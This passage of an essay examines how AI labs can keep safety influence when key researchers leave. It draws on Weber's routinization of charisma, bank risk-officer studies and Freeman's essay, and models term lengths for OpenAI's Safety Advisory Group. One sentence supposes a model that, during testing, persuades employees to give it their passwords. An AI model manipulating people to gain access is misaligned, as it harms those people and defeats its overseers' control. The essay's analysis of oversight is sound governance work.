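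The agreements are still useful to outsiders. Apollo Research will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, and OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had agreed to any of this voluntarily.

Balesni could describe the negotiations because he was there, but he will know less about the next round. A former employee's knowledge goes out of date quickly when a lab releases models every few months. Current staff could keep their old colleagues informed, but the firings may discourage them.

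Public influence can replace only some of what a champion did inside the lab. Someone like Coxon can draw far more attention to a danger than he could at a staff meeting, and can press politicians to write rules. But he can't see test results for unreleased models, and nobody has to consult him before a launch. If a safeguard fails a few days before a release, a critic outside the lab will probably hear about it too late to affect the decision.

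### Taking influence to a rival

A champion can regain that kind of access by joining another lab. Leike now leads safety research at Anthropic, according to The American Bazaar. Schulman also went there, before joining Weng at Thinking Machines. They therefore still had influence in the industry after leaving OpenAI, although the research on star analysts suggests they may have been less effective at first.

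Whether such a move makes AI development safer depends partly on where the champion was needed more. Leike may achieve more at a company whose leaders already agree with him. But if the most cautious researchers all gather at the most cautious lab, the other labs will lose the people most likely to complain, as Hirschman's public school did.

A job offer from a rival lab may also give a safety champion more influence before she leaves, because her employer would lose her skills to a competitor. This helps only if she thinks another lab would be better. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Coxon had already worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and complained that the two were focused on beating each other.

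## Whether personal influence can be turned into rules

If a lab depends on Ana's standing, an obvious remedy is to write down what she does and make it part of the job. Long before AI labs existed, religious movements and armies also had to survive the loss of someone everybody trusted.

### From a person to an office

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1922) distinguished three grounds on which people accept someone's orders as legitimate. Legal authority rests on rules, so people obey an official only within the limits of the office. Traditional authority rests on long custom. Charismatic authority rests on trust in a particular person's exceptional qualities.

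Charisma in this sense depends on what followers believe about the leader, whatever the leader is really like. Leaders must also keep proving it, and those who fail for long enough will probably lose it. A safety champion's credibility works in a similar way, but the comparison is loose because Weber was writing about people who give orders. He classed skill in discussion as mere influence, and that kind of influence is most of what a champion has.

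Weber thought that charisma couldn't last in its pure form. In the chapter *The Types of Authority and Imperative Co-ordination*, he called its conversion into something more permanent "routinization". Followers want their group to continue, and the leader's staff also want steady incomes and secure positions. When the leader disappears, they have to find a successor, and Weber listed six ways of doing it:

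- They search for a person with the right signs, as Tibetan Buddhists do for a new Dalai Lama.
- They consult an oracle or draw lots.
- The old leader names someone.
- The leader's staff choose someone.
- The position passes down a family.
- A ritual transfers the leader's special quality to a new person.

The last of these can produce an office whose power no longer depends on who holds it. Weber's example is the power to forgive mortal sins, which at first belonged only to martyrs and ascetics whom Christians personally revered. Bishops and priests later held this power by virtue of their office.

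This makes the power narrower, because an official has authority only within the job, while people might listen to a saint on any subject. The official also doesn't have to keep proving himself. That would help Ben, who could use a written power in his first week, but it would be dangerous for the lab if he judged risk poorly.

Weber wrote that in a well-developed bureaucracy, officials are loyal to the purpose of the office rather than to a person, they keep its knowledge in files, and someone always fills a vacancy. OpenAI's head of preparedness role did not yet fit this description. It was vacant for most of a year, and OpenAI divided up the work about five months after filling it.

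### What a lab could write down

Several parts of Ana's influence have a plausible written equivalent.

| What Ana does | A rule that could replace it | How the rule could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Knows that one biology test gives misleadingly low scores | A manual that describes the weakness and requires a second test | The next model makes a different test unreliable |
| Complains about the same weak safeguard every quarter | A list of open objections that executives must review each quarter | Executives approve the list without reading it |
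| Gets a reply from the chief executive at weekends | A direct reporting line, and a meeting within 24 hours of an urgent warning | The chief executive attends but doesn't take the warning seriously |
| Usually gets a launch delayed when she objects | A veto, so that no launch can proceed without the safety lead's signature | The next safety lead signs everything |

Persistence may be the easiest of these to turn into a rule, but the rule's effect depends on whether objections stay open by default. If an objection lapses unless somebody renews it, Ben has to annoy the executives every quarter to keep Ana's complaint open. He wouldn't have to do this if objections stayed open until an executive closed them and gave a written reason. The lab would also need a quick way to close trivial objections, or the important ones would get lost among hundreds of others.

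A reporting line gives Ben an hour with the chief executive, though the chief executive may not listen. The hour is still useful. Rodney Rocha never got to explain to Linda Ham why his team wanted pictures of the shuttle's wing, and a right to speak to her directly would have given him the chance.

A veto replaces Ana's power to stop a launch, but people will probably use it differently. Ana loses some standing each time she objects, so she objects only to problems she considers serious. A safety lead with a veto can be less selective and may block harmless launches. Executives might respond by choosing a safety lead who seldom objects.

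### Credibility and surprises

A lab can't require an executive to believe a safety champion's advice, but it can require her to read it and answer in writing, which makes the advice harder to ignore.

Some of the trust executives place in Ana could also extend to her methods. Suppose the lab logs every safety warning and what happened afterwards. If one of Ana's tests correctly predicted seven of the last eight safeguard failures, executives have good reason to take its next result seriously, no matter who presents it. Ben can then rely on the test's record, even though Ana's personal credibility doesn't transfer to him. This works for common failures, but for catastrophes that have never happened, the log will contain almost no outcomes to check a test against.

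Judgment in unforeseen cases is even harder to turn into rules. Suppose that during testing a new model persuades employees to give it their passwords, which doesn't cross any threshold in the lab's framework. Ana might see at once that this matters and phone the chief executive, while someone else might write it up as a curiosity.

The lab could let its safety lead delay any launch by two weeks for any reason given in writing. This rule would give Ben the authority to act on something unexpected, but he would still have to notice it.

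Weber wrote that nobody can teach charisma and that it "can only be 'awakened' and 'tested'". Good judgment is probably easier to teach, and a lab can test for it. The lab could show candidates the evidence from old incidents, hide what happened next and ask what they would have done. But these incidents would all be of kinds that had already occurred, so the answers would be weaker evidence of how candidates would handle a new kind.

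### Two banks with similar risk managers

Bank risk managers have a job much like Ana's, since they warn colleagues about dangers in profitable business. In *How experts gain influence*, Mikes, Hall and Millo compared the risk management groups of two British banks, which they call Saxon and Anglo. The groups had the same influence in theory, but in practice Saxon's did critical work throughout the bank, while Anglo's had little visibility outside its own areas of expertise.

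The researchers identified four skills that help experts compete for top managers' attention: trailblazing (finding new uses for their expertise), toolmaking, teamwork and translation (helping decision-makers understand technical material). Saxon's risk managers were strong in all four, while Anglo's were strong in only some.

The same researchers' academic paper, *How do risk managers become influential* (2014), draws on a five-year study of two UK-based banks. It focuses on toolmaking, their term for adopting, using and reworking the tools through which risk managers communicate with other managers. They argue that these tools deserve attention as well as the formal structures and personal connections that earlier research focused on.

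A tool can preserve some influence that a rule can't. If Ana designed a one-page risk summary that executives now ask for before every launch, Ben can send them the next one, and they may read it out of habit. But Ben will eventually have to change the summary, and he may not know why Ana designed it as she did.

This research shows that people in similar formal positions can have very different influence. It can't show how much of the difference was due to the risk managers' skills, because two banks also differ in other ways, such as who runs them.

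### Seventy-two banks before the financial crisis

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012), Ellul and Yerramilli asked whether banks with stronger risk management took less risk. They studied 72 publicly listed American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

For each year from 1994 to 2009, they scored the strength of each bank's risk management using six facts. Four were about the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive, whether they were among the five highest-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were about the board's risk committee: whether any of its independent directors had experience in banking and finance, and whether the committee met more often than average.

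They compared these scores with "tail risk", the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7% across the whole sample.

Banks with stronger risk management in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits in the crisis that followed. A risk management score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 11% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008.

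The relationship held in calmer years too. When Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself from 1995 to 2010, an increase of one standard deviation was followed by tail risk about 13% lower the next year. An average loss of 4.7% on the worst days would fall to about 4.1%, which is useful but wouldn't save a bank from a crisis. Comparing banks with one another gave a smaller reduction of about 5%.

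Cautious banks might appoint powerful risk officers and also take fewer risks, without either causing the other. Comparing the same bank at different times rules out a permanent difference in culture, but the bank could have become more cautious over that period. The researchers ran further tests and concluded that such changes couldn't explain the whole result, though they admit that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

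The study seems to support having formal offices, but it provides little evidence about whether an office works when its holder lacks standing. By 2008, every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer or equivalent, up from 40% in 1994, so the title no longer distinguished safe banks from risky ones. None of the six facts showed whether the risk officer could stop a trade.

Pay is also ambiguous, because a board can set a high salary for the post, which the next holder will get too, or pay a lot to keep a particular person whom everyone already respects. The findings are therefore a reason to give a safety lead high rank and an active board committee, but they don't show how effective a stranger with the same rank would be.

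A frightening incident may not lead an organization to fix weak rules. Banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management than other banks over the next decade, and they didn't strengthen it more than the others did. OpenAI may do better as it rewrites its framework after the Hugging Face attack, but the attack alone doesn't make that likely.

### The case for rules

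Freeman's *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* (1972) is a well-known argument against relying on informal influence, written about groups in the women's liberation movement that tried to do without leaders or structure. Freeman argued that any group of people who come together for long enough "will inevitably structure itself in some fashion", and that if nobody openly decides who is in charge, the well-connected people end up in charge anyway. According to Psych Safety's summary of the essay, also titled *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, an informal elite is harder to challenge than official leaders because it can deny that it exists.

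Ana's influence is open to this objection even if her cause is good. A colleague who thinks she is wrong has nowhere to appeal, because officially she only gave her opinion. A shy engineer with the same evidence may fail to persuade anyone, so whether the lab fixes a flaw can depend on who happens to find it.

Executives can be just as responsive to a trusted person who wants to go faster. A chief executive who delays a launch because Ana texts him may also skip a test because the head of sales texts him. Ana might never find out, whereas a rule requiring the test would at least give her grounds to object.

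Someone who prefers to rely on people can reply that Freeman's own premise limits what rules can achieve. If groups always develop an informal structure, one will develop around a safety committee too. Executives will still talk to their friends before the committee meets, and may have made up their minds by then.

Freeman wanted to make power visible and accountable, though, and rules can do that without abolishing friendship. Nobody can ask about a text message they don't know exists, but if the committee must record its advice and the executive must record her reasons for rejecting it, a director can later ask about both.

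### The case for relying on people

The best counterargument is that an office can be ceremonial. Ellul and Yerramilli considered whether banks appoint risk managers "without giving them any real powers" to satisfy their supervisors, while traders and executives carry on as before. Their results are evidence against this being true of banks in general, but it could still be true of a particular bank or AI lab, which would be a case of decoupling.

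Executives can also rewrite the rules that bind them. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and OpenAI's leadership decides on changes to the Preparedness Framework. If executives get tired of Ben's veto, they can reduce it to a right to be consulted. They can't take away Ana's reputation by amending a document, and if she has allies throughout the company, ignoring her may cause more trouble than changing a policy would.

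Defenders of rules can answer that executives may stop listening to Ana at any time without changing any written rule. When Anthropic weakened its policy, outsiders could compare the new version with the old one and complain. Newspapers would not have reported it if a chief executive had instead stopped answering one researcher's messages.

A lab can also make its rules harder to change by requiring approval from its board or an outside body, as Anthropic's 2024 policy did. This helps only if the people approving a change understand it. Part-time directors may rely on someone like Ana to tell them that a small change in wording removes an important protection.

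Each side is right about a different part of the job. Executives can forget Ana's access and her unresolved objections as soon as she leaves, so the lab should write them down while she is still there. Written rules do much less to replace her credibility or her ability to spot new problems.

### OpenAI's one-year terms

OpenAI's leadership appoints members of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) to renewable one-year terms. Short terms could prevent the company from relying too heavily on one person, but they also give each member less time to build standing.

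Suppose a new member gains trusted ties at Ben's rate, going from one to the maximum of six in ten months. If OpenAI replaced the member every year, the seat's holder would average 3.9 ties. The average would be 5.0 with two-year terms and 5.3 with three-year terms, so most of the improvement comes from extending the term from one year to two.

Annual replacement is a strange way to protect against losing an experienced member. If Ana would otherwise stay for five years, the lab would be replacing an experienced member every year instead of once at the end. The main benefit is that after five years, five people would have done the job instead of one, and those still at the lab could advise the current member or step in during an emergency.

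Replacing members also removes those whose judgment has worsened. Someone who has worked with the same engineers for years may start to accept their assurances too easily, and executives who trust her may not notice.

We can estimate how bad her judgment would have to be before annual replacement was worthwhile. Say that good advice does as much good as bad advice does harm, and that the effect of either depends on how many decision-makers trust the adviser. If a share m of the advice is bad, its net value is

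ties × (1 − 2m).

If 10% of a newcomer's advice is bad, its value over a one-year term is 3.9 × 0.8 = 3.1. The advice of a long-serving member with all six ties is worth 6 × (1 − 2m), where m is the share of it that is bad. This falls below 3.1 when m is more than about 24%, so annual replacement is better only if long service makes a member wrong more than twice as often as a newcomer.

A good handover makes replacement more attractive. If the departing member helps the newcomer start with three ties instead of one, the newcomer's average rises to 5.25, and replacement is better once more than 15% of the long-serving member's advice is bad. If the post carries a veto, the newcomer needs no ties to stop a launch, so the threshold falls to 10%, which is the newcomer's error rate.

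These numbers are invented, but they suggest when short terms are worthwhile. Short terms suit a post with a veto, or one where long service tends to make people complacent and the handover is good. They work poorly for an advisory post if newcomers have to win everyone's trust from scratch. SAG is advisory, so replacing its members every year would probably do more harm than good. Replacing only one or two at a time would reduce the harm, because executives would still know the others.

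But SAG's terms are renewable, so OpenAI doesn't have to replace anyone. A member could serve for ten years, and the company could come to rely on that person as much as it would without fixed terms. Leadership could also decline to reappoint objectors before they build standing, though there is no public evidence that it has done so.

Weber observed that legal protection against dismissal, such as German judges had, helps officials carry out their duties impersonally. OpenAI could apply the same idea by giving SAG members a single three-year term that only the board's Safety and Security Committee could end early. Members would have time to earn trust and no reason to please the executives who now decide on reappointment. However, a poor member might stay for three years unless the committee was willing to remove them.
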